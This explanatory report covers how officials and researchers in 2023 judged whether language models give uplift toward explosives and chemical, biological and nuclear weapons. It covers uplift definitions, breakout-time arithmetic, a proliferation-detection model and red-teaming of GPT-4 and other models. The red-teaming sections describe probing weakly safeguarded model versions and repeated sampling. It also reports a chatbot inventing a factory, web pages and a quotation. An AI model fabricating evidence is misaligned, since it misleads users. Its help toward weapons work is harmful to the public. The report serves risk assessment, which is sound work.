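# How Governments Assessed Whether Language Models Help People Make Weapons, 2023

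## What "uplift" means, and who was asking in 2023

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions in writing. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within months, officials in the United States and Britain had to judge whether such tools made it easier to build explosives or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The models clearly contained some information about chemistry and biology, as any library does, so officials needed to know how much a model added. This added help is usually called "uplift".

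### A difference from a baseline

Uplift is how much better, faster or more often someone succeeds at a harmful task with a model than without it. The baseline is what the same person could do with internet search, books and colleagues. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe uplift in experimental terms, as a shift in human performance relative to a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the model.

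Evidence that a model answers technical questions correctly doesn't by itself show that it makes a person more likely to succeed. Suppose a chatbot answers nine out of ten questions correctly. If a person with a search engine also gets nine right in the same time, the uplift on those questions is zero. If the person gets only three right, the uplift is large.

Getting answers to questions is also not the same as having a weapon. A weapons effort generally runs from an idea through acquisition and production to use. In an example with invented numbers, a person has a 50% chance of arriving at a sound plan and, given the plan, a 2% chance of carrying out everything that comes after it, so the overall chance is 1%. A model that raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second unchanged brings the total to 1.8%. One could accurately report this as "nearly twice as likely" or as an increase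 of "less than one percentage point". If the model also helped with the practical work, so that 2% became 10%, the total would be 9%.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommended analysing the whole chain, from early development to deployment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) made a related distinction between knowledge-based uplift, which appears in written plans and protocols, and "real uplift", which appears when people do the work in the laboratory.

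Estimating risk requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm a success would do, as well as how much uplift AI provides. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an example of estimating risk from uplift. Suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen of a certain complexity by 10 percentage points, and also enabled them to plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The reliability of this estimate depends on the historical cases and expert judgement behind it.

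The meaning of "uplift" has never quite settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, an American research organisation, had used the word for any gain in human performance from AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors. The AI company Anthropic used it for CBRN risks without a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used it, and then for improvements from one model version to the next, which compares models rather than human performance. Two organisations could therefore disagree about "uplift" while measuring different things.

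Official language in 2023 was similarly loose. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined one class of worrying models partly by their "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. "Lowering" implies a comparison, but the definition does not specify what was already available to non-experts.

### Why written instructions are only one input

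Materials, equipment, money and time all matter to a weapons effort, and so does tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) discussed it in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, years before ChatGPT, in response to a similar worry that cheap DNA synthesis and open genetic databases would let almost anyone engineer biology. They argued that people focused on access to materials and digital information and overlooked human practice and institutions.

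They described three kinds of tacit knowledge, following the sociologist Harry Collins. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. "Somatic" knowledge is in the body, such as practised skill at the laboratory bench. "Collective" knowledge comes from specialists in different fields working together. In one of their examples, a student with a legitimate project, supervisors and a team in iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition, had hoped to combine mathematical modelling with laboratory work. The student dropped the laboratory work after a few weeks because the project left too little time to learn the basics.

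According to *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011), even virologists who already knew the experimental system found one well-known published experiment hard and slow to repeat.

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) considered how far a language model could replace each kind of tacit knowledge. He expected muscle memory to stay largely out of a chatbot's reach. He thought models were more likely to supply unwritten tweaks to a procedure and knowledge scattered across several disciplines, since they can tailor instructions, help with troubleshooting and draw on many fields at once. In the longer run, laboratory robots might also reduce the need for skilled hands. Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative and asked for studies that compared AI with the internet. His breakdown still shows that we can't assume a lack of tacit knowledge will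 stop people, because some of that knowledge could be written down and simply hasn't been.

The barrier may also differ between kinds of weapon. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* recounts a dispute about this. One study of a cult's weapons programme suggested that chemists might be able to work from documents, while biologists would need more hands-on skill. Other scholars held that all scientific work involves tacit knowledge, and Collins extended this claim even to home bread machines that come with a manual. A result about biology therefore does not automatically apply to chemistry or explosives.

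### Who is using the model

The same answer helps some people more than others. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Batalis divided users into the scientifically naive and the scientifically knowledgeable, and assessed the tools as they stood in autumn 2023.

Naive users have little or no scientific knowledge or laboratory experience. Definitions vary in later experiments; *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, defined novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. Without a chatbot, naive users must find sources, choose between them and learn the vocabulary, and a chatbot can make all of this faster. Yet their baseline without one is well above zero. Batalis pointed to free online courses and videos, and to the 237,338 American students who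 sat the Advanced Placement Biology exam in 2022. Naive users are also poorly equipped to notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

Trained scientists can already read the technical literature and do much of the work it describes. Batalis expected them to use chatbots to speed up routine tasks, without fundamentally changing what they could do. However, an expert can spot a bad answer and has the skill to act on a good one, so a modest hint might help an expert more than a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also says that uplift may depend on the user's starting expertise, which is a reason to be careful with any single figure for a model's uplift.

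States can hire the scientists and build the facilities, so general explanations help them least. Sandbrink mentions different problems that states have had in the past, such as coordinating large teams in secret and ending up with weapons too unpredictable for governments to want to use. In *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, the White House homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025, told the law professor Jack Goldsmith that the threat of retaliation might deter a state if investigators could trace an attack quickly. She said lone individuals are harder to deter. When Goldsmith asked how much more power the models gave to a lone attacker, she said she did not think she could quantify it.

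Much of the 2023 discussion also covered biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for AI systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. Language models, by contrast, learn mainly from text and reply in prose. Because design tools took considerable skill in both biology and computing to use, Sandbrink expected them mainly to extend what skilled people could do, and language models mainly to give more people access to existing capabilities.

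CSET set out these combinations in a table of scenarios. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created, adapted the table in *Risks of AIxBio* (2024). The entries below paraphrase the commission's version.

| User | Language model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Helps gather and summarise existing knowledge. Risk: the user wrongly believes they know everything they need. | Probably out of reach without deep biology and computing expertise. No risk of concern at the time. |
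| Expert | Helps gather information, troubleshoot experiments and brainstorm. No risk of concern at the time. | Shortens research by targeting experiments better. Risk: more harmful designs, designs that evade screening, and accidental harm from poor data. |

These are staff judgements from January 2024, and the commission acknowledged that few empirical studies had measured the risk. It also treated the user's intent as a separate factor, because a well-meaning researcher could do harm by following bad output.

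The risk listed for amateurs under "language model" is overconfidence. Batalis observed that a belief in lower barriers could draw in people who had assumed such weapons were beyond them, and Sandbrink noted that more attempts mean a higher chance that one succeeds. In principle, then, a model could raise the overall risk without giving any uplift to individual attempts. An experiment that gives participants a task and scores the result would not detect this effect.

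### Who was asking, November 2022 to January 2024

Law enforcement, arms-control advisers, legislators and the people responsible for nuclear weapons all considered the question, often as one item in a much longer list of worries about AI. No single office was in charge of it.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, which outside specialists had probed for dangerous knowledge beforehand.
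- April 2023: The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and by September it had the name Frontier AI Taskforce. Its role was to build the capacity to test leading models inside government.
- 19 and 26 April 2023: In Congress, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee heard evidence on military AI, and a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep launch decisions for nuclear weapons under human control. Klare and Rostampour (2023), in *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI*, described both. The concern here was what armed forces might do with AI, a different matter from whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon.
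- 4 May 2023: The White House, which coordinated policy across the federal agencies, announced a set of AI measures that a senior official had previewed for reporters in a *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023).
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, which included safety testing before release for risks such as biosecurity.
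- 25 July 2023: AI researchers and executives testified about biological weapons, among other dangers, at another Senate hearing.
- 28 July 2023: The FBI, whose concern was crime, terrorism and espionage, briefed reporters by telephone. CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public* lists theft of AI technology, fraud, extortion and hacking among the subjects, with explosives at the end. Scripps News' *FBI worried about AI and disinformation ahead of the 2024 election* adds chemical and biological substances.
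- 24 October 2023: The British government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, a week before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the task of consulting experts and reporting to the president on AI and CBRN threats, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was to develop tests of whether models could produce dangerous nuclear, chemical or biological output.
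- 2 November 2023: At the end of the summit, Britain announced that the Frontier AI Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute.
- 16 November 2023: The State Department released a 68-page report by its International Security Advisory Board, which advises on arms control and related matters, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, had requested it, as ExecutiveGov reported.
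- January 2024: NSCEB published its staff paper on the risks of combining AI and biotechnology, written for policymakers who were weighing regulation.

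## What officials asked about explosives, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear breakout time

Officials tended to ask about all these weapons together. Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* describes the department's worry that powerful models might help foreign adversaries or terrorist groups build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had been just as broad in the document it published alongside GPT-4. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) reports that the company tested whether the model could provide the information "proliferators" would need to develop, acquire or disperse any of these weapons.

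Whether a language model helps people make weapons depends on the weapon and who is making it. One person trying to make a bomb and a government trying to build a nuclear arsenal face very different obstacles, so the same chatbot could help one a great deal and the other hardly at all. The question can be split by weapon into four. The first three are whether a model makes it easier to build explosives, a chemical weapon or a biological weapon, and the fourth is whether it shortens the time a state needs to produce the material for a nuclear weapon.

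### Explosives

The FBI raised explosives in its July 2023 briefing, but concern about online bomb instructions predates ChatGPT by decades. In the mid-1990s, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to make it illegal to publish bomb recipes on the internet, according to a Semafor article about AI and bioterrorism. Some instructions have therefore been available online for about thirty years, and any uplift from a chatbot is in addition to what they already provide.

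To tell whether a language model helps people build explosive devices, officials would need to know what share of people who try succeed, and how long they take, with and without a model. Case files don't give this directly. If police find that a suspect asked a chatbot about explosives, they know the suspect used it, but not whether the same person would have failed or taken longer with a search engine.

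A would-be bomber also has to get materials without alerting sellers or police, handle them without getting hurt, and avoid attention while preparing. Even so, one person can complete the project, and it can be short, so reading may be a larger share of the work than for the other weapons.

### Chemical weapons

Officials seldom asked about chemical weapons separately. President Biden's executive order, for example, listed them with biological and nuclear threats. Researchers were a little more specific. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN*, Stewart (2024) wrote that testing models for these risks was still a young field and that much of the work focused on chemical and biological weapons. Stewart works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute.

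Assessments should measure how much a model changes the chance that a person of a given skill level gets from an idea to a usable weapon. Skill level must be specified because a gain among experts is little evidence of whether beginners would gain too. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan a CBRN attack, but said it could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argued that OpenAI's test results did not clearly establish the claim about novices.

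People trying to make chemical weapons face several obstacles besides a lack of information. Governments restrict the sale of many relevant chemicals, the work can kill the person doing it, and making and spreading enough to cause mass casualties is much harder than making a small amount. Still, a tool that improves on documents matters more for chemical weapons than for biological ones if trained chemists can work from documents more easily than biologists can, which scholars dispute.

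### Biological weapons

At a meeting in the summer of 2023, one of President Biden's cabinet members asked ChatGPT, "Can you make me a bioweapon?" Politico reported the story, and Business Insider's *Biden's cabinet wants to know if ChatGPT can make a bioweapon* (2023) retold it in early November without naming the official. ChatGPT couldn't, and when Business Insider asked it the same question, it answered, "I can't assist with that."

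The refusal showed only that OpenAI had trained the model to turn down an obvious request. The test didn't measure how much information about biology the model contained, or whether any of it would have helped someone who lacked that knowledge.

Fortune (2023) reported that the Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings in the months before President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the president's science advisory council devoted two meetings to the subject. Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials on the danger. Semafor noted that concern had shifted from home-made explosives to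 biology, and that people repeatedly cited the biological risk as a reason for caution about making AI systems open source.

Early in 2024, OpenAI proposed measuring whether a model meaningfully increases malicious actors' access to dangerous biological information, compared with what they could already find on the internet. This was more useful than the cabinet member's question, which had no baseline, but it covers only access to information. A fuller measure would compare how many people complete the practical work with and without a model. That work also requires laboratory skill, somewhere to work, secrecy, and luck in avoiding fatal accidents.

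The US government has since lost some of the officials who would ask these questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House had removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office. Reorganisations had also broken up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

### Nuclear breakout time

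Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon once it decides to. Analysts devised the measure for states that already have nuclear facilities. For example, American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least a year.

For a state that enriches uranium, the calculation is roughly a division:

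breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ enrichment work the state can do per month

In an invented example, a state that has 1,000 units of enrichment work left and can do 250 a month has a breakout time of four months. If it already holds partly enriched uranium and has only 500 units left, the time falls to two months. Doubling the capacity of its plants would also cut the original four months to two. A chatbot changes neither the stock of uranium nor the number of machines running, so it can hardly shorten the breakout time once the state has decided to build a weapon.

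The longer-term effect on breakout time is less clear. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that language models may come to guide engineering decisions in the production of nuclear material. A state with such help might build more capacity, or build it sooner, in the years before a breakout, which would then take less time.

A state that has the material still has to design, build and check a device and fit it to something that can deliver it. Stewart points out that many steps in nuclear weapons work benefit from modelling and simulation, so help with calculation and engineering could matter here.

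When a state works on the material and the weapon at the same time, a model that speeds up the weapon work shortens the whole effort only if that work takes longer. If the material takes 4 months and the weapon takes 12, a model that cuts the weapon work to 9 months brings the total down from 12 months to 9, and breakout time is still 4 months. If the material takes 24 months, the same help saves no time, because the state still has to wait for the material. A terrorist group with no way to get material could never finish a weapon, even with that help.

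Producing nuclear material and building a weapon from it should also be assessed separately because the first is easier to detect. Allison and Herzog explain that producing the material needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while the final weapons work can be done in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Inspectors have therefore long concentrated on the material. If AI helps mainly with the later work, a government that tracks only breakout time could miss the change.

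There appears to be no public, first-hand account of an American or British official asking in 2023 whether a language model would shorten nuclear breakout time. Shoker would be a likely witness, since she writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that she led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years. However, her essay is about AI companies' vague and changing rules on military use and does not mention breakout time.

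The public record of nuclear questions includes whether humans keep control of launch decisions and whether a model can produce dangerous nuclear output. Government specialists later tested Anthropic's model Claude on nuclear topics. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Kahn, one of the outside experts who tried an early version of GPT-4, had the job of judging how it might affect the risk of unintended conflict between countries. An official could sensibly ask about breakout time, and someone may well have done so in a classified meeting, but no public record shows that an official did.

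### How much time a model could save

The same increase in reading speed saves a larger share of a project's time when reading makes up more of the project. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model cuts reading time by two thirds. A 24-month project that includes 3 months of reading gets 2 months shorter, a saving of 8%. A 3-week project that includes 2 weeks of reading gets about 9 days shorter, a saving of 44%.

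The share of time saved is *f* × *r*, where *f* is the fraction of the project spent reading and *r* is the fraction of reading time that the model removes. This is 1/8 × 2/3 for the long project and 2/3 × 2/3 for the short one. The saving can never exceed *f*, so even a model that made reading instantaneous would save 12.5% of the time on the long project and 67% on the short one.

A single statement about "chatbots and CBRN" is therefore likely to mislead. A state's nuclear programme looks like the first project, while an individual working on a simple device may look more like the second.

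The sum depends on three assumptions that may be wrong. One is that the steps happen one after another. A state can have some staff read while others build or wait for equipment, and then faster reading may save no time.

The estimated time saving also depends on the model's answers being right. In *ChatGPT*, Pan (2023) asked the chatbot who could manufacture fuel for a type of Russian power reactor. Its answer included a factory in Kazakhstan that does not exist. When Pan asked for evidence, the chatbot made up web pages and a quotation from the company's director. If the people on the 24-month project had to spend a month checking for errors like this, their saving would fall from 2 months to 1.

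The last assumption, by contrast, understates the saving, because the sum counts only the model's help with reading. If 12 of the other 21 months go on trial and error, and the model diagnoses faults well enough to cut this by a quarter, it saves another 3 months. The total saving is then 5 months of 24, or 21%, and 3 of those 5 months come from diagnosing faults.

### Stewart's framework

Stewart tried to set out systematically where such help might come in. He starts from the premise that companies selling language models to the public should take reasonable steps to keep them from contributing to weapons programmes, and he proposes a set of questions to ask of any model (he announces four and lists five):

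1. Can the model produce any output relevant to these weapons at all?
2. Does it have a distinct and new role, or does it repackage what is already online? In particular, can it hold and pass on tacit knowledge?
3. Is it reasonable and proportionate to expect the company to prevent the output?
4. Do any laws, such as export controls, already prohibit it?
5. How practical is it to control the output, given the spread of open-source models?

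Only the second question is about uplift, and the cabinet member's experiment addressed only the first. The last three are about what a company or government should do, so regulators who agree on all the facts could still answer them differently.

He then describes five pathways by which a model could contribute. His judgements apply to models as they stood in February 2024.

| Pathway | Stewart's judgement |
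|---|---|
| Brainstorming a production process and what it would require | Books and the web probably contain this already. The added value is limited, and restricting it would be disproportionate in most cases. |
| Technical assistance with a problem the user describes | Models could already diagnose text-based logs, and he thought help with images and video might soon follow. Export controls may apply. |
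| Writing code to evaluate designs or simulate process steps | Likely to be one of the main areas of help, at first by making existing specialist software easier to use. |
| Designing parts | Models appeared unable to produce working engineering designs. |
| Sending parts for manufacture | Not yet possible, but he thought it inevitable that developers would link models to manufacturing services if models learned to design. |

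The pathways are ordered roughly from text to physical objects, and his concern increases in that order. Public arguments about whether a chatbot will explain how a weapon works are about the first row, which worried him least. The third row is the one relevant to missiles, and to nuclear weapons once a state has its material, because engineers in both fields rely heavily on simulation.

Stewart reported no measurements, so the table is a guide to what people should test. He also warned that the weaknesses then keeping models harmless could disappear, perhaps rapidly, as developers improved the models and trained them on more specialised material. A filter that blocks discussion of weapons would also block researchers who study how to stop their spread, so he suggested giving some of those researchers carefully controlled access to unfiltered models.

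### Is information the bottleneck?

Many specialists answered the officials' questions with the general objection that materials, skill and organisation had always been bigger obstacles than recipes, so a language model that supplies more information changes little.

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) cited a series of headlines suggesting that AI had put sophisticated biological weapons within reach of any malicious actor, and questioned that impression. In The Decoder's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (2025), researchers in bioterrorism and health intelligence were similarly sceptical about chatbots, but thought more specialised AI systems for the life sciences might be a different matter. The political scientist Montgomery expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear weapons programmes. Complexity, tacit knowledge and weak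 institutions slowed earlier programmes.

Pan wrote in March 2023, a week before GPT-4 came out, that ChatGPT was unlikely to reveal sensitive technical facts that were not already public. But he thought it could still lower the knowledge barrier by combining scattered public material and making it accessible across languages.

The American government acted on a similar idea in 1979, when the Department of Energy sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer Howard Morland had drawn on interviews and other public information. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that the department sued because the combination revealed something that was not widely known. Combining the sources took a determined journalist then, and whether a chatbot can do it reliably has to be tested. Pan's imaginary factory is a reason to doubt that the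 models of early 2023 could.

The disagreement is partly about what people mean by "information". If it means facts, the sceptics have a strong case, and Stewart agrees with them about his first pathway. If it also includes advice on why a particular attempt failed, it overlaps with skill, which the sceptics count as a separate obstacle. Allison and Herzog expect models to supply some of this tacit knowledge. In their worst-case forecast, a leading model might rival a whole weapons design team within a few years, though they concede that models often have narrow expertise and can be less reliable than human researchers.

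Bajema (2024), in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, writes that until recently many nonproliferation specialists assumed AI, as a digital technology, would have little to do with the physical side of a weapons programme. She calls this a misperception. Simulation is a counter-example, since it can replace some physical trials. Stewart, Pan, Bajema and Herzog all have ties to the same institute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

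In 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected that some successors of the company's o3 model could, without safeguards, give "novice uplift" and let people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. This was a prediction, not a measurement of uplift. He was less worried about entirely new biological threats than about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with", Fortune (2025) reported. His concern matters for the bottleneck argument because it accepts that the information exists and is about many more people becoming able to use it.

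The word "bottleneck" also suits time better than probability. If four tasks run side by side, only speeding up the slowest one shortens the total time. But the chances of getting through successive steps multiply, as in the earlier example of a sound plan and its execution. Even if the sceptics are right that information is the easiest step, a model could still raise the total risk, unless practically everyone who tries already finds the information they need.

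The objection is strongest for breakout time, which depends almost entirely on material and plant capacity. It also holds for any group that cannot get nuclear material. It is weaker when a state has the material and is designing and engineering a nuclear weapon. For chemical and biological weapons, the sceptics and their critics in 2023 were mostly arguing about a quantity that nobody had measured.

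### A formal model of proliferation and detection

In 2025, Allison and Herzog modelled nuclear proliferation as a race between technologies that help a state build a weapon in secret (including AI, 3D printing and simulation software) and technologies that help inspectors and intelligence agencies detect it. They use "breakout" to mean a covert attempt to get a weapon, so their results concern the chance of hiding a programme rather than the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb.

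They define a Relative Advantage Index as RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is the capability to evade detection and D the capability to detect, both on an abstract scale. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detectors begin 30 points ahead. P then follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here *g* is the growth rate and *t* is the number of years. D changes in jumps because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. In the ordinary case, D gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7.

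The gap between the two determines the chance of catching a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The formula gives about 98% when detectors lead by 10 points and about 12% when they trail by 10. It therefore works almost like a switch, and the result depends mostly on the year in which P overtakes D.

The remaining input is how often states try. Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance per year that a state will, based on about ten technologically advanced states with a 0.5% chance each. They compare this with the record since 1991, in which four clear clandestine efforts came to light. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about 6% a year. In some runs they also let the rate climb towards 20% once proliferators have a large and obvious lead, on the theory that states that had held back would then try.

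The table shows the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years. It covers three growth rates for P, each with ordinary detection and with a "moonshot" programme of larger and earlier detection upgrades.

| Doubling time of P in its early growth | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot detection, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
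| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the 7-month case, P overtakes D after about one year. Roughly 90% of attempts escape detection over the remaining nine years, so the expected number of undetected attempts is about 0.05 × 0.9 × 9, or 0.4. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. In the 36-month case, P overtakes D only after 6.3 years, and the moonshot programme prevents this for the whole decade.

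Better detection can nearly keep up if AI improves concealment at a moderate pace, but it helps little if AI improves concealment very fast. In that case, Allison and Herzog conclude, governments would have to slow the spread of the technology, for instance with export controls or limits on releasing models, or give states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

The weak point of the model is its growth rate. For the 25-month case, the two scholars cite the doubling time of transistor counts and the interval between the releases of GPT-4 and o3, neither of which measures how well anyone can hide a nuclear programme. They assume that AI helps and work out the consequences, so their model cannot be used to test whether the sceptics are right about information. They say they offer it as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction.

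They keep a ceiling on P even in the fastest scenario, because material and physical throughput would limit a state however good its design software became. Raising the ceiling from 120 to 140 increases the expected number of undetected attempts by only about 15% in the fastest cases. They and the sceptics agree on this point.

The paper also contains two errors. A simpler version of the detection formula, printed earlier in the paper, has the wrong sign, so detection would improve as proliferators pulled ahead. The paper also claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases, but by the formula above, the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90% to 85%.

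Apart from the pace of technology, the assumption that most affects the results is how strongly states respond to an opening. When Allison and Herzog raised this setting from 1 to 5, the expected number of undetected attempts more than doubled. The setting describes political decisions, and they chose it for plausibility because there is no precedent from which to estimate it.

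## What experts found when they questioned the models

The first evidence officials received came from specialists who questioned a model. In this method, which developers call red-teaming, people act as adversaries to find out what harmful help a system gives. Most red-teaming has no control group, so it shows what a model will tell someone but not whether that person could have done as well without it.

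### GPT-4 and the search engines

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4. More than 50 took part, from fields including education, law, chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. OpenAI published their findings in a "system card", a document about a model's risks, appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One section of the card covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

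The testers worked with early versions of GPT-4, including one with very little safety training. They chose questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and the answers were no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information and present it in terms a non-expert can understand, which it thought would most help people without scientific training.

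Unlike the cabinet member's question to ChatGPT, this test had a baseline, and it was probably the closest officials had to a measurement of uplift in March 2023. But OpenAI gave few details. It did not say how many questions were tested, how many people researched them or how much time they saved on average. Nor did it say whether the same person researched each question both ways. If so, whichever tool came second had an advantage, because the tester already knew what to look for.

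The testers were also specialists, while the conclusion was about beginners. A specialist recognises a correct answer and stops, but a beginner has to check it, which could use up the hours saved. Even if the saving were real, a saving of this size would matter far more to a one-month project than to a two-year one.

OpenAI wrote that access to GPT-4 alone is "an insufficient condition for proliferation", because proliferation also requires equipment and controlled materials that are often hard to get. It added that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for proliferation.

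The testers also found that many answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong. The wrong answers often looked persuasive. Longer answers contained more errors, and requests for multi-step instructions were more likely to produce vague or inaccurate answers. GPT-4 could rework some publicly known compounds, but the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.

However, GPT-4 also gave useful criticism of plans that the testers proposed, which is closer to the help a knowledgeable colleague provides. A search engine can't do this, so comparing research times doesn't measure it.

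Another tester connected GPT-4 to other software, including a literature search and a chemical database, and used them together to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI chose a harmless compound and warned that someone could do the same with a dangerous one. Testing the chatbot alone may therefore understate what a skilled user could do with it.

OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers probably skewed the exercise towards risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. It called the exercise useful but not comprehensive.

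Lauren Kahn, the tester who assessed the risk of unintended conflict between countries, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she had spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked the safety training. She was looking for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google. She found the answers' step-by-step detail "a little bit novel", but said, "I didn't think it was that scary." She added that perhaps she just wasn't malicious.

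Kahn's verdict and OpenAI's don't really conflict. She mostly examined disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, so her lack of alarm is weak evidence about chemistry or biology. Her interview is relevant to the search-engine result, however. According to the Bulletin, nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods, which suggests the hours saved were the testers' impressions from an informal trial.

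John Burden, who studies the evaluation of AI systems at Cambridge, was not sure that research was the biggest obstacle to getting such a weapon, and worried more that the model would shorten the research. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, noticed that GPT-4 did not seem to give the scientific steps that come after getting the materials.

OpenAI published few examples from the weapons tests. Shoker, who worked on them, explained on Twitter that the aim was to inform well-meaning readers "without informing bad actors". Specialists use the term "information hazard" for a true finding that could cause harm if published. Avoiding that harm is a good reason to withhold examples, but it meant that officials and the public had to take the results largely on trust.

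### Gryphon Scientific's questions

In February 2023, Gryphon Scientific, a small American biosecurity firm, began testing language models for their developers. Rocco Casagrande, the former weapons inspector who briefed the White House, was its managing director. He described the work that December for a Senate forum on AI, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023).

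Anthropic had approached Gryphon first. The firm's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge at each stage of a biological weapons effort, from choosing an agent to using it. A fixed list was an improvement on free exploration because testers could count failures as well as successes and put the same questions to the next model.

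Gryphon found that leading models could give useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that the models could troubleshoot common problems with the virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. Sandbrink had earlier suggested that chatbots might give this kind of help by supplying the unwritten tweaks to a procedure. The team member's judgement was one specialist's opinion of written advice, and nobody tested the advice in a laboratory.

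A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Gryphon asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or made up information, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. They answered a few critical questions correctly nearly every time.

"At least some of the time" is a low bar when there are ten tries. If a model is right 30% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is

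1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97, or 97%.

If a model passes by giving at least one right answer in ten tries, a model that is right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing. A model that is right 30% of the time gives, on average, three right answers and seven wrong ones, and a novice may not know which are which.

A novice who asks a model the same question several times could go with the most common answer. This works if the model's errors vary, because only the correct answer then repeats, but not if it keeps making the same mistake. Some errors do recur. GPT-4's testers found that it repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity.

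Relying on a model becomes harder when a plan needs several correct answers. Suppose it needs six. An expert who asks each question ten times can pick out the correct answer whenever it appears, but a novice who asks once and believes each reply will fail if any of the six is wrong.

| Chance that a single answer is right | Expert gets all six right | Novice gets all six right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 0.07% |
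| 60% | 99.9% | 4.7% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 53% |

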